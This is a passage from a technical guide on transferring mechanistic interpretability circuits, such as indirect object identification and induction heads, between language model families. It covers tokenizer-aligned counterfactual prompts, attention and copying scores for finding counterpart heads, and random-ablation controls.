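The contrast is large for induction and factual recall, and the number of ablations doesn't simply follow model size. The IOI results are weaker. Pythia-160M barely passes the behaviour check, since its logit difference of 0.29 makes the right name only 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one. *Pattern Selectivity* measured 4.00 in Pythia 1B, about ten times what Venkatesh found in the slightly larger Pythia-1.4B. The prompts or the scoring must differ in some way, and until somebody finds out how, the IOI comparison may rest on prompts that the Pythia models handle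 badly.

The way ablations are counted also makes Qwen's circuits look more concentrated than Pythia's. The ablations set values to zero, and because Qwen's query heads share value heads, zeroing one value head disables six or seven query heads in these models, compared with one in Pythia. Venkatesh treats this sharing as the reason Qwen's circuits are concentrated, but some of the gap would appear even if both families spread the work over equally many query heads. Ablating Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven would be a fairer comparison.

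In the two larger Qwen models, the bottleneck, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall, is in layer 0, the first layer. A head there may matter because all later processing depends on it. *Pattern Selectivity* found something similar in OLMo 1B, where removing five random heads, all from layer 0, cut accuracy on continuing sequences such as days of the week by an average of 57.5 percentage points. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle layers, which did no damage, but a random head from layer 0 would have been a better control.

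The counts also depend on the method. Pythia-6.9B required 93 ablations on facts that all three Pythia models could recall, but only 4 on all the facts it could recall itself. In Pythia 1B, which has standard attention, Xu cut induction accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25% by disabling three heads chosen for their attention patterns.

Even with better controls, comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5 can't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. The two families also differ in normalisation, the order of operations within a layer, tokenizer, training data and training recipe, and any of these could produce the same contrast. Testing more sizes within each family wouldn't help. Venkatesh acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate architecture from training, and says that doing so would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. An easier partial test would compare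 Llama 2 7B, which has standard attention, with Llama 3 8B, which has grouped-query attention, although their training data and tokenizers differ too. For now, researchers porting a circuit from GPT-2 to Qwen shouldn't treat fewer important heads as evidence of a different algorithm.

### Software that gives different models one interface

Interpretability software hides many of these differences. TransformerLens rebuilds each model in its own code, so the output of head 6 in layer 9 has the same label in GPT-2 and Llama. NNsight runs the developer's original code and lets researchers intervene in it. This keeps the computation unchanged, but the names of the parts still differ between families. nnterp, a wrapper for NNsight, adds common names.

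A circuit discovery method may work better on some architectures than on others, even when one library runs it on all of them. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that uses TransformerLens to run circuit discovery on more than 200 architectures. Six of its 13 discovery algorithms have been tested on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The other seven have been validated only on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2. One of the six, contextual decomposition, handles rotary positions and the gated MLP blocks of newer models only approximately. If it found a different circuit in Llama than in GPT-2, the approximation could be the cause.

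TransformerLens also rewrites a model's weights when it loads them. The demo uses four such simplifications on GPT-2 small, which preserve its predictions but change its internal values:

- Folding the normalisation weights into the matrices that follow them.
- Centring everything that writes to the residual stream, so that each vector has a mean of zero. This is harmless with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway, but would change the output of a model with RMSNorm.
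- Centring the output matrix, which shifts all logits by the same amount. Logit differences stay the same, except in a model like Gemma 2 that compresses its logits afterwards.
- Replacing each head's query and key matrices, and its value and output matrices, with simpler ones that have the same product. Rotary models don't allow this for queries and keys, because the rotation comes between them.

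TransformerLens can process GPT-2 and Llama differently even when the researcher loads both with default settings. This makes comparing raw activations risky and can also change what zero ablation removes. In GPT-2, each head's values include a constant bias. Zeroing a head in the original model removes that bias, but TransformerLens normally moves it into the layer's shared bias, so zeroing the head leaves it in place. Mean ablation gives the same result in both versions.

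The library also adds a start token by default, even for models like GPT-2 that were trained without one, because this often makes their behaviour more stable. Before a port, it is worth loading the target model without the simplifications and comparing its logits on a few IOI prompts with those from the developer's own code, using identical tokens in both.

### A port to a model without attention heads

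Mamba is a language model without attention. It processes text from left to right, and each layer updates a fixed-size memory, called a state, at every token. Before that update, a short convolution in each layer mixes the current token with the few before it. Mamba has no attention heads that could attend from the final word to "Mary", so the attention signatures from GPT-2 small don't apply. It does have layers and a residual stream, so activation patching still works at a chosen layer and position.

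In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) adapted patching and a version of edge attribution patching to Mamba's architecture and worked out part of the circuit for indirect object identification. Much of the information about the names passed through layer 39. That layer's convolution moved each name one position forward, and its state stored the names linearly, as directions that the researchers could identify.

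Moving a name one position forward resembles what the previous token heads do in GPT-2 small, where the induction heads use the result to detect the repetition. To claim that the shift plays the same role in Mamba, a researcher would have to show that Mamba also uses the shifted name to detect the repetition.

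## Rebuilding the prompts for a new tokenizer

A prompt that works in GPT-2 small can be unusable in another model because the new tokenizer may split a name, a year or a space differently. Patching then swaps activations between unrelated words.

### Why the two prompts must line up

Patching inserts each activation at the layer and position it came from. In GPT-2 small, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens. Counting from 0, the second "John" is at position 9 and the final "to" is at position 13. The counterfactual replaces the second "John" with "Mary" and has the same length, so the two prompts differ only at position 9.

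Less common names break this pattern. Nanda points out in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* that " Alexander" is one token, while " Neel" splits into " Ne" and "el". Replacing the second "Neel" with "Alexander" in "When Alexander and Neel went to the store, Neel gave a drink to" therefore shortens the prompt from 16 tokens to 15. Position 14 holds "drink" in the original and the final "to" in the counterfactual. Patching a name mover head at position 14 inserts its output at "to" in the counterfactual run into the original run at "drink", so the result mixes the effects of the name and the misplaced word. Software that pads the shorter prompt may not raise an error.

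Gradient methods have the same requirement. Seth and colleagues explain that edge attribution patching subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens and the same target position.

Averaging over many prompts also requires each position to play the same role in all of them. When Wang and colleagues computed mean activations for ablation, they averaged only within a template, since the same position could hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. With a new tokenizer, the position of a role may vary even within one template. If "store" is one token and "car dealership" is several, the second "John" will be at different positions in different prompts. The safest approach is to store the position of each role separately for every prompt and average by role.

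Token positions don't need to match between the source and target models, because each model is patched only with its own activations. The second "John" can be at position 9 in one model and position 10 in another, for example because only the second model's prompt has a start token, as long as the code looks up the name by its role.

### A procedure for building the new prompts

1. List the positions that the circuit hypothesis mentions.
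2. Keep only words that are a single token in the source model and in every target model.
3. Generate new original and counterfactual prompts from those words.
4. For each pair and each tokenizer, assert that the two prompts have equal length, that they differ only where intended, and that each role's position holds the expected word.
5. Score the source and target models again on the new prompts.
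6. Report how many words and prompts were lost at each step.

For indirect object identification (IOI), the first step gives five positions: "Mary", the first "John", the word after it, the second "John" and the final "to". Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) note in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that all 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates share these five roles, and that these roles are enough to build a faithful circuit.

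The second step has to test each word in the form it takes in the prompt. Mueller and colleagues checked the names in the MIB benchmark by tokenizing "I am {name}" in each of their models, which tests each name with a leading space. That is the wrong test for a template that begins with a name. If the first "John" opens the prompt and the second has a space before it, GPT-2 receives two different tokens, and a head that detects repeated tokens may miss the repetition. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* avoids a similar problem in sequences such as days of the week by putting a space before the first item.

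The two prompt sets apply the single-token filter to different extents. MIB has 40,000 IOI prompts built from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Mueller and colleagues report the single-token check only for the names. That is enough to keep each prompt aligned with its counterfactual, because the counterfactuals change only names, but places and objects that span several tokens still shift the positions of later roles from prompt to prompt. *Pattern Selectivity* requires every token in every prompt to be a whole word in all three of its tokenizers. Its 500 IOI prompts use one template, 42 names, six places and six objects, so every role has a fixed position for each order of the names, but the prompts vary much less.

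Generating new prompts from the words that remain single tokens is better than deleting bad prompts from the old set. Suppose the target model's tokenizer splits 10% of the names, and each name in a prompt is drawn independently. Deletion would then keep 81% of prompts with two names (0.9²), but only 59% of prompt pairs whose counterfactual uses three further names (0.9⁵). Deletion can also upset the balance between prompts that mention "Mary" first and those that mention "John" first. Generating new prompts restores the number of prompts and the balance, but not the lost names.

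Prompts with matching lengths may still fail to pose the task. In the greater-than task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with two digits that make a later year. Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-2 small was right on 100% of these prompts and Llama-3-8B on 0%, although all the prompts had the same number of tokens. Llama 3 splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit. Its training data presumably never contained the token "17" followed by another two-digit number, and it produced whitespace instead, a failure that only the behaviour check catches.

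The three tokenizers in *Pattern Selectivity* merge years that begin with 19 into larger tokens, so the model can't supply the last two digits as a separate token. The study dropped those years and kept those that begin with 14 through 18.

The number of prompts that pass the behaviour check depends on how a correct answer is defined. Haklay and colleagues kept only the IOI prompts that each model answered correctly. On prompts that mention the right name first, GPT-2 small was right 92.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B 71.7%, so the filter removed over a quarter of the Llama prompts. In Mueller and colleagues' tests of the closely related Llama-3.1 8B, the right name was the most likely next token on 69% of prompts but was more likely than the wrong name on 100%. A filter that only compared the two names would therefore have removed almost no prompts. Under either rule, the comparison should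 use only prompts that pass in both models, because otherwise the two circuits would be found using different sentences.

The CircuitKIT library automates many of these checks. Before circuit discovery, it tests for equal token counts, single-token answers, accuracy and a usable logit difference, then rates the data green, yellow or red. By default, it drops pairs whose lengths differ. It can also pad the counterfactual with neutral tokens, but Seth and colleagues prefer dropping because padding can add spurious signal to the scores.

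### Choosing the counterfactual

Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, for example, the experiment measures how the model chooses the right name over a random name. Their benchmark has eight counterfactuals for each IOI prompt. The table adapts the main ones to the example sentence and adds the one Wang and colleagues used.

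| Change | Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary, John, John | Mary | – |
| Swap the repeated name | Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is repeated, and where the answer is |
| Swap the first two names | John, Mary, John | Mary | Only where the answer is |
| Make both swaps | John, Mary, Mary | John | Only which name is repeated |
| New names, same pattern | Max, Fred, Fred | Max | The names, but not the pattern of repetition |
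| New third name | Mary, John, Bob | None | No name is repeated |
| Three unrelated names | Dan, David, Sarah | None | The names, and no name is repeated |

Swapping the repeated name is the easiest option with a new tokenizer because it needs no extra words, and the prompt lengths match whenever the two names have the same number of tokens. The swapped prompt also has a clear answer, so the logit difference changes sign.

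This swap can't reveal every part of the circuit. The two prompts are identical up to the second "John", and these models process text from left to right, so all activations before that point are identical too, and patching them has no effect. The previous token heads in GPT-2 small act at the word after the first "John", so this counterfactual can't detect that contribution in any model. The version with a new third name, which Mueller and colleagues use to find circuits, has the same limitation. Finding the previous token heads requires a counterfactual that changes the first two names.

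The three kinds of swap can separate the name and position signals that S-inhibition heads send in GPT-2 small. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but keeps the name the same, while making both swaps changes only the name. The ordinary patching score doesn't work when only the first two names are swapped, because the answer is "Mary" in both prompts and the score would divide by the gap between their logit differences, which is near zero. A researcher can instead patch only the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the swapped prompt into the original. If the name movers rely on position, the logit difference should fall.

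Using three unrelated names removes the most information. Wang and colleagues used such prompts for both path patching and mean ablation, so a large drop can come from losing either the names or the repetition. They call these prompts "ABC", but MIB uses that label for prompts in which only the third name is new. As a result, two studies that both report an ABC counterfactual may have run different experiments.

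Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of which token to change matters in GPT-2 small. They replaced the second mention of the subject with the other name, patched each head in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference as the metric, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three name movers. They recommend trying changes to several different tokens, since each traces different information through the model.

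#### Noise in place of a replacement name

When suitable words are scarce, an alternative is to add random noise to a name's embedding (the vector that represents the token). This keeps the lengths matched because the tokens don't change, but Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping names and found that noise disturbs the circuit as well as removing information. On ordinary prompts, the name movers' attention to the right name averaged 0.58. After a swap, they attended to the new right name in the same way. After noise, their attention was 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

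Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the whole logit difference after a token swap, but only about half after noise. Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate token head that helps with the task, appear to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens wherever possible and using noise only when prompts can't be aligned. Noise would be a poor basis for rejecting the hypothesis that a circuit exists in another model, because a head that seems to be missing may only have been disrupted by the noise.

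#### Why the measure matters too

Zhang and Nanda also advise against measuring patching effects by the probability of the right answer, because a probability can't fall below zero. After they swapped the repeated name, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. The negative name mover 11.10 had an effect of −0.022 and was missed, because the detection threshold was about −0.027. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and the method missed both negative name movers. The logit difference detected both heads with either counterfactual.

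The logit difference also cancels out the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. When names span several tokens, though, it compares only the first tokens, so if both names begin with the same token, the result is zero even if the model assigns one name a higher probability.

### The same position can hold one digit or three

A patch at the same position in two models can test different things if their tokenizers split numbers differently. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied how six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They patched each position and reported effects at the first digit of each number, which were positions 3 and 9 in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-7B but positions 3 and 7 in Llama 3.

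The gap comes from differences between the tokenizers. Mueller and colleagues report that Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 split numbers into single digits, and Haklay and colleagues report that Llama 3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token followed by a one-digit token. These rules give exactly the reported positions if there is a start token at position 0 and the space before each number is a separate token. For Qwen2.5, the start token would come from TransformerLens, which Bhardia and colleagues used.

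| Position | Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | start token |
| 1 | Is | Is |
| 2 | space | space |
| 3 | 1 | 192 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | > |
| 6 | 3 | space |
| 7 | > | 198 |
| 8 | space | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | ? |

Counting tokens this way can also check published positions. For numbers with d digits, the second number in Qwen2.5 should start at position d + 5, which matches the 7 and 9 that Bhardia and colleagues report for two and four digits. For eight digits the formula gives 13, but they report 11, which would fit six-digit numbers. A saved list of the tokens would show whether the prompts or the reported position is wrong.

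Bhardia and colleagues made each counterfactual by swapping the two numbers, so "Is 1987 > 1923?" became "Is 1923 > 1987?". Their "first digit" patch, at position 3, moves one digit in Gemma 2 and three in Llama 3. In Gemma 2, that position holds "1" in both prompts and everything before it is the same, so patching it does nothing. In Llama 3, it holds "198" in the first prompt and "192" in the second, so patching it before the first layer is equivalent to changing 1923 to 1983.

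The difference is less extreme with random numbers, but it remains. If both numbers are drawn uniformly from 1000 to 9999, the first token is enough to tell which is larger in about 89% of pairs in Gemma 2, where it holds one digit, and 99.9% in Llama 3, where it holds three. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes all respond to the most significant digit, but in Llama 3 their patch can't separate the effect of that digit from the effects of the next two.

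Patching whole numbers would make the test fairer, using positions 3 to 6 in Gemma 2 and positions 3 and 4 in Llama 3. The swapped pairs don't suit this, because replacing the first number in "Is 1923 > 1987?" with 1987 produces a tie. A better counterfactual changes only one number. For example, "Is 1907 > 1923?" differs from the original "Is 1987 > 1923?" only in the third digit of the first number, so patching that number restores the original question in both models.

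### Naming spans by role

For some tasks, no useful word is a single token in every model. The circuit hypothesis can then refer to spans, such as "the first number" or "the repeated name", and the number of tokens in each span depends on the model's tokenizer. To patch a span, the researcher replaces the activations at all of its positions together.

The original and counterfactual versions of a span still need the same number of tokens. A name that splits into two tokens, such as " Neel", can be paired with another two-token name. The pairs may differ between models, because a name that has two tokens in GPT-2 may have one or three in Llama 3. If equal lengths are impossible, a researcher could patch only the last token of each name, where the model has processed the complete word. But the unequal lengths shift every token after the name, so this works only as an exploratory test.

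Haklay and colleagues extended this idea to automated circuit discovery. Standard methods give each connection one score for the whole prompt, so a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can score near zero because the effects cancel. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues compared the top 1% of connections with and without this cancellation. The two lists differed by 17.1%, while lists made by applying the same scoring method to different samples of prompts differed by 3.9%.

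Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each connection separately at each position, including attention from one position to another. To combine prompts of different lengths, it uses a schema, an ordered list of spans that covers the whole prompt. For the example sentence, the schema they wrote by hand is:

When | Mary | and | John | went | to the store, | John | gave a drink | to

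Each span counts as one position, however many tokens it has. The score of a connection between two spans is

span score = average over prompts of (sum of the scores of all token-level connections between the two spans)

The method then builds a circuit from the span scores. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, it converts each chosen connection back into all the token-level connections it stands for.

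In GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, circuits found this way matched the full model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position. But the choice of spans affects how faithful a circuit is. On the greater-than task, Haklay and colleagues asked a language model to write the schema, and it put all four digits of the starting year in one span. Small circuits built from that schema were less faithful than those built from the human schema, which separated the first two digits from the last two. When the researchers also told the language model which tokens most affected GPT-2's answer, it split the year the same way the humans had.

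For IOI in Llama-3-8B, schemas written by a language model also gave slightly more faithful circuits than the schema people had designed around GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 spans may not fit the way Llama does the task. A researcher porting a circuit should therefore test the source model's spans first, since they express the hypothesis, and then try other ways of dividing the prompt before concluding that the target model has no matching circuit.

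Adding up scores within a span can still cause cancellation on a smaller scale, because effects of 0.4 and −0.4 at two tokens of a name sum to zero. Circuit sizes should be counted in spans, because token-level sizes are hard to compare across tokenizers. Between two four-digit numbers, for example, a head can carry information along 16 pairs of positions in Gemma 2 (4 × 4) but only four in Llama 3 (2 × 2). A schema also requires prompts to have the same spans in the same order. Haklay and colleagues had to analyse prompts beginning "Mary and John" separately from those beginning "John and Mary", because merging the two names into one span would have mixed the signals that the circuit has to distinguish.

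### What filtering leaves out

Single-token filtering makes an experiment cleaner by narrowing the task. A name usually gets its own token because it was common in the text used to build the tokenizer, so the remaining names are mostly common English ones, and testing more models can only shorten the list. A successful port on the 42 names in *Pattern Selectivity* supports the claim that a head copies common single-token names, but it doesn't establish that the head can handle other names, such as "Neel".

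Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test sets. This tests whether a circuit depends on particular words, but the private names are also single tokens. A second set of prompts with two-token names, matched in length within each pair, would test whether the circuit works beyond single-token names. The score should come from the first token of the answer, using names whose first tokens differ. Once " Ne" is in the prompt, predicting "el" mostly requires completing a name that has already appeared, which an induction head could do without identifying the indirect object.

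The source model, GPT-2 small, also needs this second test because Wang and colleagues used only single-token names. If both it and the target model fail on two-token names, the failures show a limit of the original claim and are not evidence that the families differ.

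## Finding the counterpart attention heads

Pythia 1B has 128 attention heads, and a researcher can't tell from their layer and head numbers which of them, if any, plays the same role as name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. The researcher can look for heads that attend in the same way, write the same kind of output, or lower performance on the same task when removed. A head can match in one of these ways but not the others, so a single match only makes it a candidate.

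### Attention signatures

An attention signature is a measurable attention pattern that identifies a type of head. In the formulas below, A[i, j] is the share of a head's attention from position i that goes to position j, and "end" is the final word of the prompt.

| Type of head | Score | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Mean of A[i, i − 1] | Any text |
| Duplicate token | Mean of A[i, earlier copy of token i] | Text with repeated tokens |
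| Induction | Mean of A[i, i − L + 1] | A block of L random tokens, repeated |
| Name mover | A[end, Mary] / max(A[end, first John], A[end, second John]) | IOI |
| Subject-attending | max(A[end, first John], A[end, second John]) / A[end, Mary] | IOI |

The induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, measures how much a head attends from the current token to the token that followed its previous occurrence. When a block of L tokens repeats and the current token is at position i, that earlier token is at position i − L + 1. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured a version of this score in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They drew 50 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common 4% of the vocabulary, and repeated the block four times. Random tokens work well because the model can't use grammar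 or facts to predict what comes next. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or higher, and some scored up to 0.98.

Another model family may need different tokens. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for an interpretability library, uses a repeated string of 20 digits because uniformly random tokens tend to confuse Gemma. An induction head should then attend 19 tokens back. About six heads clearly did, although most started a token or two late. Some digits repeat by chance within the string, and the heads attended weakly to the digits after those repeats. Scores from digits in Gemma are therefore hard to compare with scores from random tokens in Llama, so it is safer to rank heads within each model.

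Xu instead uses a ratio called selectivity, which divides a head's attention to the target by a baseline. The threshold is 50 for induction heads and 100 for previous token heads. The printed formula sets the baseline at 1/(T − k), for T tokens and k target positions. With one target in a 256-token sequence, no head could score above 255, yet Xu reports previous-token selectivities of 27,776 and 98 million. The baseline is presumably the head's average attention to the other positions, which can be close to zero. If so, a head in the same example passes the induction threshold with only 16.4% of its attention on the target, since 0.164 / (0.836/255) is 50.

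A head can have a high ratio while giving little attention to the tokens being compared. The two IOI ratios in the table come from *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, which counts a head as subject-attending if its ratio is at least 2 and it puts at least 0.1 of its attention on the subject. The paper's name-mover ratio has no minimum for attention. A head that gives "Mary" 1% of its attention and each "John" 0.1% would score 10, higher than any head in OLMo 1B (the best scored 4.25). The subject ratio also accepts heads that attend to the first "John", whereas the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small attend to the second. Reporting the raw attention next to each ratio would show both problems.

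### Copying scores from a head's weights

Attention can't distinguish name movers from negative name movers, because both attend to "Mary". What differs is the output. If a head puts all its attention on a token t with vector x_t, it writes x_t W_OV, where W_OV is the product of the head's value and output matrices. Multiplying by the model's output matrix W_U, after the usual normalisation, gives the head's effect on every logit:

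logits(t) = x_t W_OV W_U

The copying score is the share of names t for which t's logit is among the five highest in logits(t). Wang and colleagues used this test for the name movers in GPT-2 small, taking x_t from the residual stream after the first layer's MLP block. Flipping the sign of the logits gives the matching test for negative name movers.

Elhage and colleagues summarize a head without using prompts. They compute Σλ / Σ|λ|, where the λ are the eigenvalues of W_E W_OV W_U and W_E holds the starting vectors of all tokens. A value near 1 suggests that the head generally raises the logit of whatever token it attends to.

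Copying scores carry over well to models with rotary position embeddings because the rotation doesn't change the value and output matrices, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. In a model where groups of query heads share keys and values, each query head's score uses its group's value matrix and the head's own part of the output matrix.

A name mover candidate should attend to "Mary" and also copy the names it attends to. A high copying score isn't enough by itself. Earlier research had found high copying scores among less relevant heads, which is partly why Crosbie and Shutova relied on prefix matching alone.

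### Tracing induction and successor heads across families

Induction heads have passed causal tests in several model families. In one task, Crosbie and Shutova gave Llama-3-8B ten examples and had it tell letter sequences like "X H X H" from random ones. It was right 91.3% of the time. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores cut its accuracy to 59.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while ablating random heads from the same layers cut it only to 85.9%. When they instead blocked only these high-scoring heads' attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one, accuracy fell to 65.3%, so losing this attention pattern accounts for most of the drop.

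Xu found induction heads in three models of about 1 billion parameters. Removing three or four of them nearly eliminated correct answers on repeated random tokens in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, but the models had been right only 1% to 5% of the time before the removal. In OLMo, correct answers fell from 20 to one out of 2,000 sequences. Removing the eight or nine strongest previous token heads also cut accuracy to 0.3% or less in all three models, as expected if induction heads depend on them. The controls for this second test are doubtful because Xu reports exactly the same three control results as for the smaller induction sets. This suggests that the controls were reused and matched neither the number of previous token heads removed nor their layers.

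Successor heads attend to the current item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday", and raise the logit of the next one. According to *Pattern Selectivity*, Gould and colleagues (2024) found them in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and several other models. Xu looked for them in the three larger models by measuring attention from the last item to itself. The top heads in OLMo and OLMoE gave that item 98% and 95% of their attention. In Pythia 1B, the top head, 3.5, gave it only 7% and gave the previous token 91%. Head 3.5 ranked first because so little attention was left for the baseline. It is also Pythia 1B's strongest previous token head, so the ablations of "successor" heads and previous token heads overlap. A better screen would adapt the copying score to check whether a head turns "Tuesday" into "Wednesday".

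### Matching attention patterns without a named role

Researchers can also compare whole attention patterns without deciding in advance what a head does. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for copies of the same model trained from different seeds. For head a in one copy and head b in the same layer of another, they flattened the two attention matrices into vectors and took the cosine similarity, averaged over 100 prompts:

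s(a, b) = average over prompts of cos(vec(A_a), vec(A_b))

In each of the other copies, the match for head a is the head b with the highest s(a, b). The stability of head a is the average of these highest values.

Bali and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of 24 small models and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 small. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through, a range that includes the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Since copies of the same model shared an architecture, tokenizer and training data, matches in another family are likely to be even weaker.

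The stability score also depends on how the models are trained and tested. It fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and rose in the deeper models when the researchers trained them with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights smaller. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within an early or late layer resemble one another more than heads within a middle layer do. The first layer's high score may partly reflect this, since a close match is easier to find among similar heads.

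Attention sinks can also inflate the similarity. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a head's attention when no other token is relevant, because the attention weights must sum to one. Suppose that, at the end of the IOI prompt, two heads each give 0.8 of their attention to the first token, and the remaining 0.2 goes to "Mary" in one head and "John" in the other. The cosine similarity of their attention rows is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, although the first head looks like a name mover and the second like an S-inhibition head. Leaving out the first token reduces the similarity to zero.

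#### Why the tokens have to match

Comparing attention matrices by cosine similarity requires identical tokenization. If one tokenizer splits a prompt into 14 tokens and another into 15, the matrices have 196 and 225 entries, and their cosine similarity is undefined. If the token counts match but the splits differ, the similarity can be computed, but it compares attention between different words.

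Pooling attention by role could get around this. For two spans of text u and v, the pooled attention is

Ā[u, v] = (1/|u|) × (sum of A[i, j] over all i in u and j in v)

where |u| is the number of tokens in u. This is the average share of attention that goes from a token in u to the whole of v. The nine spans that Haklay and colleagues defined for the IOI prompt would turn every head into a 9 × 9 matrix, whatever the tokenizer. Pooling hides differences within a span, so it suits roles that the hypothesis already defines in terms of spans.

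#### How far to trust depth

Bali and colleagues also allowed matches between heads in different layers. Scores rose slightly, and most matches stayed at a similar depth. Xu found a larger shift in depth in a 51-million-parameter model trained from six seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. Xu tracked each head's participation ratio, roughly the number of directions in which its output varies across prompts. With one seed, this identified four heads in layer 0. Removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers cut it only to 83%. With the other five seeds, the method identified heads in the last three layers. A search limited to the same layer would miss such counterparts.

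How well a head's relative depth carries over between model families seems to depend on whether they share an architecture. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how a measure of each head's attention varies over ten bins of relative depth. The resulting profiles correlate at 0.78 between models in the same family, 0.82 between families that share an architecture, and 0.37 between architectures. Depth should therefore be a poorer guide to counterpart heads when moving from GPT-2 to Llama than when moving between two families with Llama's architecture. The profiles don't show which individual heads correspond.

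#### Best match and one-to-one matching

Choosing the best match for each head separately allows several source heads to share one target head. One-to-one matching doesn't. Suppose two source heads have these similarities to two target heads:

| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Source B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Best match assigns both A and B to X. One-to-one matching pairs A with Y and B with X, because their total of 1.65 is higher than the 1.20 from pairing A with X and B with Y.

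Tran and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of heads with the smallest total difference in weights. They measure the difference between two heads by adding the squared differences between their query-key products and between their value-output products. In tests on layers with four heads, the chosen pairing ranked between second and fifth, on average, of the 24 possible ones. The models in those tests were identical except for a retrained first attention layer, so their weights used the same coordinates. Models from different families have unrelated coordinates and often residual streams of different widths, so this measure wouldn't work for them. The same algorithm could still use pooled attention, with 1 − s as the difference between two heads.

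Best match, which pairs each head with the most similar head in the other model, is usually a better starting point for porting a circuit than one-to-one matching. GPT-2 small has three name movers, but a target model might do the same job with one head or six. One-to-one matching would then leave out some real counterparts or pair them with unrelated heads. With best match, a generic head, such as one that attends mostly to the first token, can become the counterpart of many others. Repeating the search from the target back to the source would reveal this.

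### Matching by effect

A head's attention pattern can be poor evidence of how much a model's performance depends on that head. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking heads in 17 models that complete patterns such as AAABAAAB. Removing the top 12.5% of heads ranked by patching effect lowered performance by 43 percentage points more than removing random heads. When heads were instead ranked by an attention pattern that resembles shifts in human gaze, removing the top heads did less damage than removing random ones. The difference was 14 points when 30% of heads were removed.

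The more direct test is to ablate the candidates, both together and one at a time. In Penzai's Gemma 7B tutorial, disabling four particular heads stopped the model from copying repeated digits, but restoring any one of them brought the behaviour back. Ablating the heads one at a time would have missed all four. Single ablations are still needed because a group can contain heads with opposite effects, which partly cancel out.

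Researchers can also find heads by measuring the effect of disabling them, without examining attention patterns. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, disabled random subsets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and fitted a linear model that gives most heads an effect of zero. With 100 subsets, they found five heads in Llama-3.1 8B that, when disabled, cut accuracy by 41 points on school maths problems but by only 1 point on general benchmarks. A separate study of arithmetic had already identified two of those heads and found that each tends to attend to a different operand.

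This search could find counterparts that attend differently from the source heads, but it assumes that the effects of removing heads add up. The four interchangeable heads in Gemma violate that assumption. If each run disabled 10% of heads at random, all four would be disabled together in only about one run in 10,000.

#### Matched random controls

Removing several heads can hurt a model's performance whatever those heads do. A matched random control therefore removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Removing the candidate heads should hurt performance clearly more than removing these random sets.

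One random set of heads is not enough for a reliable comparison, because results can vary widely between sets. Xu removed random heads from Pythia 1B to match a set of induction candidates. Accuracy on the induction task, normally 4.05%, rose to 36.05% with one random set. With eight others, it averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Ten sets are better but still few for a significance test, because the candidates would have a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of doing more damage than all ten by chance alone. With nineteen sets, that probability would fall to 5%.

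Random controls are least reliable in the earliest layers, where some heads support almost everything the model does. In Llama-3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues found that removing head 1.29 alone cut maths accuracy by 81 points and general benchmark scores by 38. A random set that includes such a head will look far more important than one that doesn't.

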